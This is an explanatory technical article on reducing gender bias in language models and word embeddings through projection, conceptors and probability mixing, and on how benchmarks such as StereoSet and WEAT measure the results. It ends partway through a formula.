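# Reducing bias in language models by adjusting probabilities, and whether the output still resembles real language

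## How language models assign probabilities, and what bias and real language use mean

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the text before it. Developers train it on very large collections of human writing, so its estimates reflect both the grammar and the stereotypes in that writing. For about a decade, researchers have tried to weaken those stereotypes, a practice they call debiasing, by changing the probabilities or the internal numbers the model uses to compute them. Debiasing usually makes the model less like the text it learned from, which raises the questions of whether it still resembles the way people write and whether it should.

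*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), defines social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural imbalances of power. This definition covers harms of representation, such as stereotypes and slurs, and harms of allocation, such as a résumé screener that preserves unfair hiring. The survey also describes the term as subjective and normative, so two papers can both report that a method lowered bias but mean different quantities. Much of the experimental work concerns gender and occupation, where pronouns are easy to count and government statistics provide a basis for comparison.

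### From text to probabilities

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "The nurse said that", the model first looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers set during training so that words used in similar ways have similar embeddings. Many layers of computation then combine the embeddings into a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. The model uses the hidden state to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In most designs, each token has its own list of numbers for this step, and the model computes the logit by multiplying each number in that list by the corresponding number in the hidden state and adding the products.

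Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, an adjustable setting. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, used this form to sample stories at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. At a given temperature, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. Because the total must stay at one, changing a single logit changes the probability of every token.

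The model outputs only probabilities for the next token. A decoding procedure then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This section uses an invented example in which, after "The nurse said that", the model gives "she" a probability of 0.60, "he" 0.15, and all other tokens combined 0.25. Random sampling at temperature 1 produces "she" four times as often as "he". Temperature 0.5 squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities, so "she" comes up sixteen times as often. A procedure that always picks the most probable token never produces "he" here. A decoding method chosen for another reason, such as making text more predictable, can therefore exaggerate a skew well beyond what the model learned.

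Masked language models such as BERT, an influential early model from Google, fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it instead of continuing a text. They use the same softmax step.

Developers can correct bias at any point in this chain. They can alter the training text, retrain the model toward a different objective, edit embeddings or hidden states, adjust the logits or probabilities during decoding, or rewrite the finished text. The choice affects what else changes. For example, editing the hidden state shifts the logit of every token whose list of numbers overlaps with the edit, which may include words that developers didn't mean to affect.

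Changing one token's logit changes the probability of every token, because the softmax normalizes them together. Suppose an engineer lowers the logit of "she" by 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, to bring it level with "he". Both pronouns then have a probability of 0.27, but the combined probability of all other tokens after "that" rises from 0.25 to 0.45. To make the pronouns equal and keep the other tokens at 0.25, the engineer has to lower the logit of "she" by 0.47 and raise that of "he" by 0.92, which gives each pronoun a probability of 0.375.

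### Measuring the distance from human text

The usual measure of how well a model predicts human writing is perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | the tokens before it) )

with the sum running over all N tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

To compare two probability distributions directly, researchers use the KL divergence:

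KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) × ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms it is measured in nats. The order matters because KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ. If people choose the next token according to P while the model predicts Q, the model's expected log perplexity at that position is the entropy of P, the lowest value any model could reach, plus KL(P‖Q).

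In the nurse example, assume that the original probabilities match what people write exactly, and that people go on writing as before. The correction to 0.375 for each pronoun then costs

0.60 × ln(0.60/0.375) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.375) = 0.282 − 0.137 = 0.145 nats.

The other tokens contribute nothing because their probabilities have not changed. Perplexity at this position rises by a factor of exp(0.145), or about 16%, which is the smallest increase possible when making these two pronouns equally likely. The cruder edit, which only lowered the probability of "she", adds 0.234 nats and raises perplexity by about 26%.

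Sixteen percent is a large change, but a normal evaluation would miss it. If one token in 100 is a position of this kind and the rest of the text is unaffected, the average loss per token rises by 0.00145 nats, and perplexity over the whole text rises by only about 0.14%. A perplexity of 20 becomes 20.03, which a results table with one decimal place would show as no change. So when a paper reports that debiasing left perplexity intact, the probabilities in sentences that mention people may have changed drastically or not at all. Measuring perplexity separately at the positions a method targets and everywhere else would show which happened.

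A second limitation of perplexity is that it measures how probable human text is under the model, which is only weak evidence of whether the model's own text looks human. If a model were changed to write gibberish for half of its documents and behave normally for the rest, any human document would keep at least half of its former probability. Its log probability would therefore fall by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, over the whole document. For a document of 500 tokens, perplexity would rise by at most 0.14%, the same figure as before, though any reader would notice the gibberish at once.

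### Equal shares, population shares, and what people write

The sums above use human text as the standard, but debiasing methods often aim for other proportions. The proportions a method aims for are its target distribution. One option is to make "she" and "he" equally likely after "nurse". Another is to match the pronouns to the actual proportions of women and men in the job. The third is to match the proportions in human writing.

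These can require opposite changes. Suppose a labour survey, also invented, finds that 90% of nurses are women. Matching the survey while holding the other tokens at 0.25 would raise "she" from 0.60 to 0.675 and cut "he" to 0.075. Equal shares would require lowering "she" and raising "he". Matching the survey changes the distribution by 0.033 nats, less than a quarter of the change needed for equality, but someone who wanted equal pronouns would say it had made the model more biased.

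Gallegos and colleagues define these ideas formally. Equal neutral associations means that words for different groups are equally likely in a neutral context. Replicated distributions means that the model's word probabilities for each group match those in a reference dataset, so whether a model meets this definition depends on the dataset chosen. They conclude that there is no universal specification of fairness. The dispute over which target is right also applies to methods that retrain a model toward a chosen ratio.

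Even equality has two readings. It can mean that "she" and "he" are equally likely given "nurse", or that "nurse" is equally likely given "she" and given "he". Bayes' rule connects them:

P(she | nurse) / P(he | nurse) = [ P(nurse | she) / P(nurse | he) ] × [ P(she) / P(he) ]

A model can satisfy both readings only if the two pronouns are equally common overall, so it must violate at least one where "he" is more common.

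Human writing may not match the population it describes, because writers choose what to mention. It is well known that people call a blue banana "the blue banana" and a yellow one just "the banana". If gender worked the same way, writers would specify it mainly when it was unexpected, as in "female carpenter" or "male nurse", and text would over-report exceptions. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, tested this on 37 occupation nouns. They counted the gender adjectives attached to those nouns in about 119 billion words of Reddit comments and 3 billion words of Wikipedia, and compared the counts with US labour statistics for 2023.

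The data did not support the banana theory. The correlation between how lopsided an occupation is and how often writers mention gender was close to zero, at 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia. On Reddit, the share of women in the occupation did predict mentions, with a correlation of 0.49 (0.51 in the paper's detailed results). Writers there used both "female" and "male" more often for jobs that women dominate, which Ju and colleagues take as a sign that people see such jobs as more gendered in general. The sample is small, at 37 nouns, and a correlation of 0.49 leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained, but the result is enough to rule out the assumption that text reflects the workforce with only slight noise.

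It also complicates the idea that "real language use" is a single standard. The effect was clear on Reddit and weak on Wikipedia, where house style discourages adjectives that editors think unnecessary. When Ju and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 write new versions of the Wikipedia articles from their titles and first 256 words, the correlation was weaker still, so a model can drift from human habits even without debiasing. Matching real language closely is also not always desirable. Most of the Reddit examples the researchers looked at for occupations dominated by women contained derogatory or sexually explicit content, which a model that matched Reddit perfectly would reproduce.

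People's beliefs about occupations also influence language models, and these beliefs can differ from the statistics. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four chat models of that year ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. They compared the models' choices with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems, and with US labour figures. They measured agreement using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For "he", the choices had a tau of 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the labour figures. For "she", the values were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.46. The team had also used such ratings to pick its occupations, which may have skewed the comparison.

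Later evidence strengthens this point. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) ranked 106 occupations by the gender of characters in generated stories. In all ten models tested, the ranking was closer to human ratings than to labour data, even though the models now over-represented women. For first names, however, model probabilities did reflect the real distribution of gender for each name. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found this by asking models whether a given name was male or female and applying the softmax to just the two gender logits.

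Kotek and colleagues expected correcting bias to be difficult and imperfect, because a model trained on scraped text is designed to reproduce the patterns in that text, and any correction has to steer it away from that design. They still saw reason to correct models. Today's gender proportions are partly the result of past barriers to women, and in their view a model that repeats those proportions helps to preserve them.

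It is not certain that the skew comes from the training text, as their argument assumes. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) looked for gender preferences in sentences that should not provoke any. The team counted which words occur near "he" and "she" in the Pile, a large public training collection, and selected 500 that lean toward neither. ChatGPT wrote sentences around these words, and the team made a "he" and a "she" version of each. They also filtered two older sets of sentences about occupations in a similar way. A model counted as neutral on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. Across 28 models, the share of neutral pairs ranged from 9% to 41%. For "We appreciate that he's here", 22 of the 28 models favoured the male version.

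Arithmetic may explain part of this. The word filter checks that a word is about equally likely given "he" and given "she", while the neutrality test requires "he" and "she" to be equally likely given the words. These are the two readings of equality described above, and if "he" is more common in the training text, a model that copied the text perfectly would fail the test. But a general surplus of "he" cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model favoured different pronouns in different sets of sentences. In the shortest of the new sentences, the share of pairs where Pythia 12B, a model trained on the Pile, favoured "she" was 21 percentage points higher than the share where it favoured "he". In the two older sets, "he" led by 46 and 55 points. Belem and colleagues looked for other patterns in the sentences and found no obvious one.

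In debiasing, the uncorrected model is therefore itself an imperfect stand-in for human writing. A small KL divergence between the model before and after correction means that the correction changed the model's probabilities only slightly overall. Finding out whether the correction moved the model closer to or further from what people write requires a comparison with human text.

### StereoSet and its scores

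Many debiasing papers measure their success with StereoSet, a collection of 16,995 test items about gender, profession, race and religion. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2021), in *StereoSet*, hired American crowdworkers to write the items and had five other workers check each one. An item offers three ways to complete or continue a text. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (meaningless). The evaluation compares the probabilities a model gives to the options and computes two percentages:

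- The language modelling score, lms, is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives a meaningful option a higher probability than the meaningless one. The ideal is 100.
- The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50.

Both are averages over the 321 groups and professions in the collection. A third number, the idealized context association test score or icat, combines them:

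icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

In their 2020 preprint, Nadeem and colleagues derive the formula from three requirements: a perfect model should score 100, a model that always picks the stereotype or always picks the anti-stereotype should score 0, and a model that guesses at random should score 50. The base version of BERT has an lms of 85.4 and an ss of 58.3, so it scores 85.4 × (100 − 58.3) / 50, or 71.2.

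Among the models in the 2021 paper, those with higher language modelling scores (lms) also tended to have higher stereotype scores (ss), with a rank correlation of 0.87. Nadeem and colleagues call this unfortunate and perhaps unavoidable as long as models learn from real text. This correlation is the main reason to report the two scores together. A method can lower ss to 50 simply by making the model worse, since random guessing also gives an ss of 50.

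The stereotype score treats an even split between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices as ideal, so a model that matched human writing would normally be marked as biased. It also ignores the strength of each preference. A probability of 0.51 against 0.49 counts the same as 0.99 against 0.01, and a model that is strongly stereotyped on half the items and strongly anti-stereotyped on the other half gets a perfect 50. The score also depends on how the evaluator computes probabilities for masked models. RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, scored 50.5 under one method and 58.5 under another, so the same model looks either almost unbiased or about as biased as BERT.

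*CrowS-Pairs* (2020), the other benchmark that appears often in this literature, tests for nine types of bias using 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the words identifying a social group. Its makers now warn on the project page that the data may not be a good indicator of bias, because of problems that outside researchers reported in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021). That paper examines four benchmarks built from contrasting sentences and reports that such benchmarks frequently fail to make clear what they measure.

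StereoSet's lms is a weak measure of natural language because it tests only whether a model ranks a relevant option, such as "soft" or "determined", above an irrelevant one, such as "fish". A model could lose much of its grammar, vocabulary or sense of style and still rank these options correctly. Nadeem and colleagues said that evaluating a model's full language ability was beyond the scope of their work. They avoided perplexity because models with different vocabularies split text into different tokens, which makes their perplexities incomparable. That is a good reason when comparing BERT with GPT-2, but it does not apply to a model and its own corrected version, which normally share a vocabulary. Papers on debiasing still often use lms for that comparison. In the nurse example, the original and corrected models would both pass a test of this kind as long as they ranked "she" and "he" above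 "banana", and the score would not reflect the 16% rise in perplexity at that position.

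## Removing a gender direction from word embeddings

One way to change what a language system predicts is to edit the embeddings it starts from. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) popularized this approach in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, before today's chat models existed. They worked with word2vec, a program that learns one embedding, or vector, of 300 numbers for each word from the words that tend to appear around it. These embeddings are static, so "nursing" has the same vector in every sentence, whether it refers to a profession or to feeding a baby.

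The vectors came from Google News articles. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled each one to length 1 and measured the similarity of two words by the dot product of their vectors, the same multiply-and-add calculation that produces a logit. At this length, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

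Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" by arithmetic. The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues worried about using such vectors in products. In their hypothetical example, two student web pages differ only in the names John and Mary, and a search engine ranks John's page higher because computer science terms lie closer to male names.

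### Finding the direction

The difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" isn't parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man", partly because words have other meanings. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and "grandfather" is also a verb used of regulations. The team therefore took ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John, and computed the principal components of their differences, the directions that account for most of the variation among them. The first component explained far more of the variation than any other, so the team used it as the gender direction, g, with length 1.

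The dot product w·g then gives the gender component of any word w. Its average absolute value over 327 occupation words was 0.08. On the simpler line from "he" to "she", the occupations at the female end included "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those at the male end included "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". Positions on this line had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is.

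Counting direct pairings would have given the wrong gender association for some of these words. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", yet the vector for "nurse" lies closer to "female", because word2vec uses all the contexts in which a word appears, not only direct pairings.

### Neutralising and equalising

The correction, which later papers call hard debiasing, begins by deciding which words should keep their gender. The team picked 218 words, such as "brother" and "queen", with the help of dictionary definitions, and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the three million words and phrases in the full collection. Every other word counts as neutral and loses its gender component:

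w′ = (w − (w·g) g) / ‖w − (w·g) g‖

The term (w·g) g is the part of w that points along g. Subtracting it is the projection step, and dividing the result by its length restores the vector to length 1.

An invented example in two dimensions shows the effect. Let the first number be gender, so that g = (1, 0), and let

- nurse = (0.6, 0.8)
- she = (0.8, 0.6)
- he = (−0.6, 0.8)

"Nurse" has a similarity of 0.96 with "she" and 0.28 with "he". Removing its gender component of 0.6 leaves (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). The similarities are now 0.6 with "she" and 0.8 with "he", so neutralising has made "nurse" closer to "he" than to "she". This happens because "she" and "he" also differ in the second number, which the projection didn't change.

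The equalise step deals with this. For each pair of gendered words, it takes the midpoint of the two vectors, removes the midpoint's gender component to get a vector ν, and places the two words symmetrically on either side:

ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

Here the midpoint is (0.1, 0.7), ν is (0, 0.7), and the square root is 0.714. "She" moves to (0.714, 0.7) and "he" to (−0.714, 0.7). "Nurse" now has a similarity of exactly 0.7 with both. (In two dimensions every neutral word ends up at one of two points, which would be useless. With 300 numbers per word, 299 dimensions remain to tell words apart.)

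This is a geometric version of the equal-shares target, and it applies regardless of what people write. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out a drawback. People say "grandfather a regulation" and never "grandmother a regulation", so a language model should assign the first phrase a higher probability, but equalising the two words removes that distinction. They also tried a softer version that balances reducing bias against preserving the original similarities, but it removed less bias.

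### The tests before and after

To measure the result, the team had a program list the 150 word pairs that best fitted the pattern "she is to x as he is to y", and asked ten crowdworkers to judge each pair. The share of pairs that at least half the workers called stereotyped fell from 19% before hard debiasing to 6% after. The number they considered appropriate stayed about the same, and "ovarian cancer" still matched "prostate cancer". The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician".

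Much of this improvement follows from the algebra. The difference between two neutralised words has no gender component, and the difference between the equalised "she" and "he" lies entirely along the gender direction, so the cosine between the two differences is zero. A pair such as "nurse" and "surgeon" can therefore no longer score as an analogy, and any stereotyped pair that remains must contain a word from the list of gendered ones. Because the test measures the quantity that the method sets to zero, it couldn't have detected bias stored elsewhere.

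Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, accept that embeddings contain human biases but argue that the way researchers used analogies exaggerated some of those biases and perhaps hid others. Standard analogy programs can't return a word from the question, so "doctor" was never a possible answer to the doctor puzzle, and a change from "nurse" to "physician" may only mean that the program now picks the nearest remaining synonym.

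The team also checked that the vectors still worked as a description of English. On two standard collections of word pairs, the score for placing related words close together went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1. On a general test of analogies it stayed at 57.0. That is good news for ordinary vocabulary, but the reason for it is less encouraging. The similarity of two words splits into two parts:

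w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + (similarity in the other 299 dimensions)

If two occupations have typical gender components of 0.08, the gender direction contributes 0.0064 to their similarity. Hard debiasing would lower a similarity of 0.50 to 0.497, or to only 0.45 if both components were 0.3. The vectors stayed useful because the method barely changed the similarities between most words.

### What the projection leaves behind

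Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that this applies to stereotypes too. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Debiasing removes the link to "she" from all of these words, so the group stays intact.

They ran several tests on the vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had published, using the original vectors to decide which words had been male or female. In one, they took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, excluding words like "mother", and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. In another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and used it to predict the former gender of 4,000 others. They also counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had been male, and compared this count with the word's original bias.

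The same tests were run on GN-GloVe, a set of word vectors that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch in 2018. They designed the training to put most gender information in a single number in each vector, which users could then drop.

| Test | Google News vectors: before → after hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe → GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match original gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
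| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Correlation of original bias with male neighbours, all words | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

Guessing would score 50% on the first two tests. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that these methods mostly hide bias. The gender direction measures a word's gender association well, but it doesn't determine that association. They are concerned about programs that screen résumés. Such a program can discriminate without seeing the word "she", because it can learn from past decisions to mark down one stereotypically female word and then extend the penalty to words with similar embeddings.

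The figures are for the most gendered words in the vocabulary, so the 89% would probably be lower for ordinary words. The classifier also picks up some differences in subject matter. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp". A classifier that separates clothing and childcare from sport can sort many of these words correctly without relying on stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are similar for more legitimate reasons. Removing everything that predicts gender would therefore remove part of what the words mean.

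Would a stronger correction do better? Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, replaced the single projection with a conceptor, a matrix that shrinks many directions by different amounts. It measures how much a list of gendered words varies along each direction, σ, and keeps the fraction

1 / (1 + α²σ)

of that direction, where α is an adjustable setting. With α = 1, a direction with σ = 4 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one with σ = 0.1 keeps 91%.

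They tested the result with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). Each word's score is its average cosine with one group of words, such as male names, minus its average cosine with another, such as female names. The effect size is the difference between the mean scores of two sets of words, such as career and family words, divided by the standard deviation of the scores across both sets. Zero means no difference, and the maximum is 2.

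On the Google News vectors, the career–family effect was 1.81 before debiasing. Hard debiasing reduced it to between 1.55 and 1.59, depending on the list of gendered words, and the best conceptor reduced it to 0.84. Results for mathematics and the arts varied much more. The effect was originally 1.00, and conceptors built from different word lists produced values from −0.49 to 1.10. Hard debiasing reversed it to about −1.1, linking mathematics with women as strongly as the original vectors linked it with men. Gonen and Goldberg tested the published hard-debiased vectors and still found the usual association between mathematics and men, so even the sign of the remaining bias seems to depend on how a team carries out the procedure.

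Conceptors changed scores for ordinary word similarity more than hard debiasing did, raising some and lowering others. With GloVe vectors, one score fell from 76.0 to 70.9 and another rose from 28.4 to 34.5. Karve and colleagues cite Gonen and Goldberg in conceding that WEAT may fail to detect remaining bias.

### Embeddings as a record of how people write

Some users want embeddings because of the gender associations that these methods treat as a fault. Caliskan and colleagues found that ordinary text contains the associations that psychologists measure in people with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly someone pairs words such as names and adjectives. Vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text linked flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. They also linked European American names with pleasant words and African American names with unpleasant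 ones. Some associations matched facts about the world. In the draft of the paper, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) report a correlation of 0.90 between the gender association of 50 occupation words and the share of women in those jobs.

The draft concludes from this that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". A program that reads old job advertisements to work out whether men or women held those jobs needs the link between occupation and gender, even though a program that judges job applicants shouldn't use it.

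Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, showed that word embeddings can track changes in gender stereotypes over time. They used separate embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century, trained on American books and other texts. They scored each occupation by comparing its distance from the average of the male words with its distance from the average of the female words. In every decade from 1910 to 1990, the scores tracked women's share of the job in census data, and the average score moved toward neutral from the 1950s on, as more women entered these occupations. The gender associations of adjectives also changed, with a sharp break between the 1960s and 1970s, during the women's movement. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but had dropped out of the top 100 by 1990.

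In modern Google News vectors, the share of women in a job explained 46% of the variation in the scores. But when Garg and colleagues entered both this share and crowdworkers' stereotype ratings into one regression, only the ratings still predicted the scores. The vectors therefore reflect attitudes about jobs, not just who holds them, which is an advantage for a historian of attitudes. Kotek and colleagues later found a similar pattern for "he" in chat models.

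Hard debiasing would make this measurement useless. If the male and female words are equalised pairs, every neutral word is equally far from both averages, so Garg's score is zero for every occupation in every decade. A historian could still recover part of the signal from each word's neighbours, for the reason Gonen and Goldberg give, but with more noise.

In *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022) extend the conceptor method to the hidden states of BERT and GPT models, but acknowledge that removing gender or race signals may "severely hamper" a model's use in gender studies or work on critical race theory. Researchers still use word vectors to study gender. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (2023) applied WEAT to vectors from 82 language editions of Wikipedia, among other texts, and found stronger stereotypes in richer and more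 individualistic countries. *Sexist textbooks* used word2vec to study 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries.

A historian and a hiring company don't have to use the same vectors, and nobody in this dispute really denies it. Hard debiasing works on a finished file and leaves the original unchanged, and storing both copies takes a few gigabytes. Garg and colleagues say their aim is "not to debias" but call debiasing important for sensitive applications, and Caliskan and colleagues say that remedies must fit the application. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend the corrected vectors by default but allow for the originals in special cases. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) presents a tool that lets users set the strength of hard debiasing separately for each group of words. As long as someone keeps the originals available, researchers' need for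 them is a poor reason to leave a hiring product uncorrected, though it does call for labeling vectors clearly.

Keeping separate copies doesn't resolve the objections to the corrected product itself. In their draft, Caliskan and colleagues call debiasing "fairness through blindness". It changes a system's picture of the world instead of how the system acts on that picture, and prejudice can return through proxies, an effect Gonen and Goldberg measured three years later. Bryson (2016), who co-wrote the draft, added in a blog post that AI that doesn't use language as people do will be more alien and harder to understand, and asked whether technology companies should be the ones to choose new norms for language. Her first worry applies little to hard debiasing, which barely changes how most words relate to each other. It would matter much more for a method strong enough to break up the clusters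 that Gonen and Goldberg found.

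## Removing bias directions inside text-generating models

Hard debiasing works on a finite vocabulary, so an engineer can exempt words such as "grandmother" and correct the rest. A model such as BERT or GPT-2 computes new hidden states for every text it reads, and nobody can list all possible texts. To use projection inside these models, researchers had to find a gender direction among the hidden states and decide when to remove it. They found several ways to identify the direction, but mostly gave up on deciding when to remove it and removed it everywhere.

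### From word pairs to sentences

*Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method now known as SentenceDebias and tested it on BERT and ELMo, an older model whose vector for a word also depends on the sentence. The researchers collected sentences with gendered words from Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit posts and dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, among other texts. They swapped the gendered words to make pairs, such as "his fans walked out" and "her fans walked out". They then ran both versions through the model and applied principal component analysis, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done with word pairs, and treated the leading components as the gender directions. To correct a sentence's vector, they subtracted its projection onto those directions.

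The team measured bias with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which places WEAT's words in simple sentences such as "This is a doctor". BERT's average effect size, ignoring signs, fell from 0.354 to 0.256 when the team found the bias directions from varied, natural sentences, and to 0.298 when it used simple templates. Debiasing BERT's word vectors one by one and averaging them gave a worse result, 0.861. Debiasing also sometimes overcorrected, which the average doesn't show. On one test of career and family words, the effect went from 0.108 to −0.437, a larger bias in the opposite direction.

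SentenceDebias skips the equalise step, because nobody can collect every sentence that contains "man" or "woman". It also removes gender from every sentence, even those where it belongs. Liang and colleagues say that a correction should leave "she gave birth to me" alone, but they found it too hard to separate such sentences from neutral ones. This matters for natural language because a model needs the gender of "the woman" to continue "The woman lost" with "her keys".

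The tests they ran afterwards could detect only part of this damage. They trained a new classifier on the corrected BERT vectors for each task, so it could adapt to whatever information remained. A model that generates text with its existing output layer can't do this. Accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 92.7% to 89.1%, and the score for recognising grammatical sentences fell from 57.6 to 55.4. The researchers suggest that pronouns may no longer match their context after the correction.

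### Removing whatever a classifier can find

Instead of choosing gender directions from word pairs, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier find them. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, such as gender, from the vectors. For two groups, the classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and adds the results, so its weights define a direction.
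2. Project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which this weighted sum is zero. The classifier now gives every vector the same answer.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and continue until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

The repetition matters because gender information is spread over many directions. On GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier initially separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. Ten rounds reduced this to 54.4%, while removing ten directions defined by hand-picked pairs, such as "she" and "he", reduced it only to 80.7%. After 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3%, and the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found in vectors debiased by earlier methods were almost gone.

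A small neural network, which can combine numbers in non-linear ways, still recovered the words' former gender with 85.0% accuracy. Professions also kept many of their old neighbours, and the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues say they designed INLP to remove only linear information. This limit matters less at a model's last hidden state, from which the model computes logits linearly, than in earlier layers, which feed into further non-linear computation.

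A more realistic test used BERT vectors to predict people's professions from online biographies. Over 300 rounds, INLP roughly halved the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession, from 0.184 to 0.095, but overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since a classifier that uses gender as a clue to profession becomes less accurate without it.

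Later researchers questioned whether so many rounds were necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection based on the average vectors of the two groups. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the other relationships between words less, though INLP produced better WEAT scores. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that every projection also shortens the vectors, which would eventually shrink to zero. Whether INLP preserves meaning therefore depends heavily on the number of rounds.

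### Mixing original and projected predictions

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, brought INLP into text generation. (Three members of the SentenceDebias team, Paul Pu Liang, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Louis-Philippe Morency, also worked on this paper.) They wanted GPT-2 to predict similar words after "The man worked as a" and "The woman worked as a". At each step, their method computes the usual next-token probabilities and a second set from the projected hidden state, then mixes them:

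P_new(v) = α × P_projected(v) + (1 − α) × P_original(v)

The weight α ranges from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which uses only the projected predictions, as in ordinary INLP.

In the nurse example, the original model gives "she" 0.60, "he" 0.15 and all other tokens 0.25. If the projected model gives each pronoun 0.30 and the other tokens 0.40, in their old proportions, then setting α = 0.5 gives "she" 0.45, "he" 0.225 and the rest 0.325. This halves the gap between the pronouns, from 0.45 to 0.225, but the KL divergence from the original is only 0.046 nats, less than a quarter of the 0.194 nats at α = 1. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so small changes add little. This helps explain why Liang and colleagues often found that the first improvements in fairness reduced language performance only slightly. Any method that mixes predictions this way would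 have the same advantage.

Mixing also limits how much probability a token can lose. With α = 0.5, every token keeps at least half of its original probability, so the perplexity of any text can at most double. But mixing does much less to limit how much probability unsuitable tokens can gain. At α = 1, the team saw many rare and irrelevant tokens become likely while sensible ones became less likely. They explain that GPT-2's logits for different tokens lie close together, so a small change in the hidden state can reorder them. If rare and irrelevant tokens made up 10% of the projected distribution, they would still make up at least 5% of an equal mix, or one token in 20, which a reader would notice long before perplexity doubled.

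The team therefore also tried setting α separately at each step:

α = Σ P_original(v) × q(v) / Σ P_original(v)

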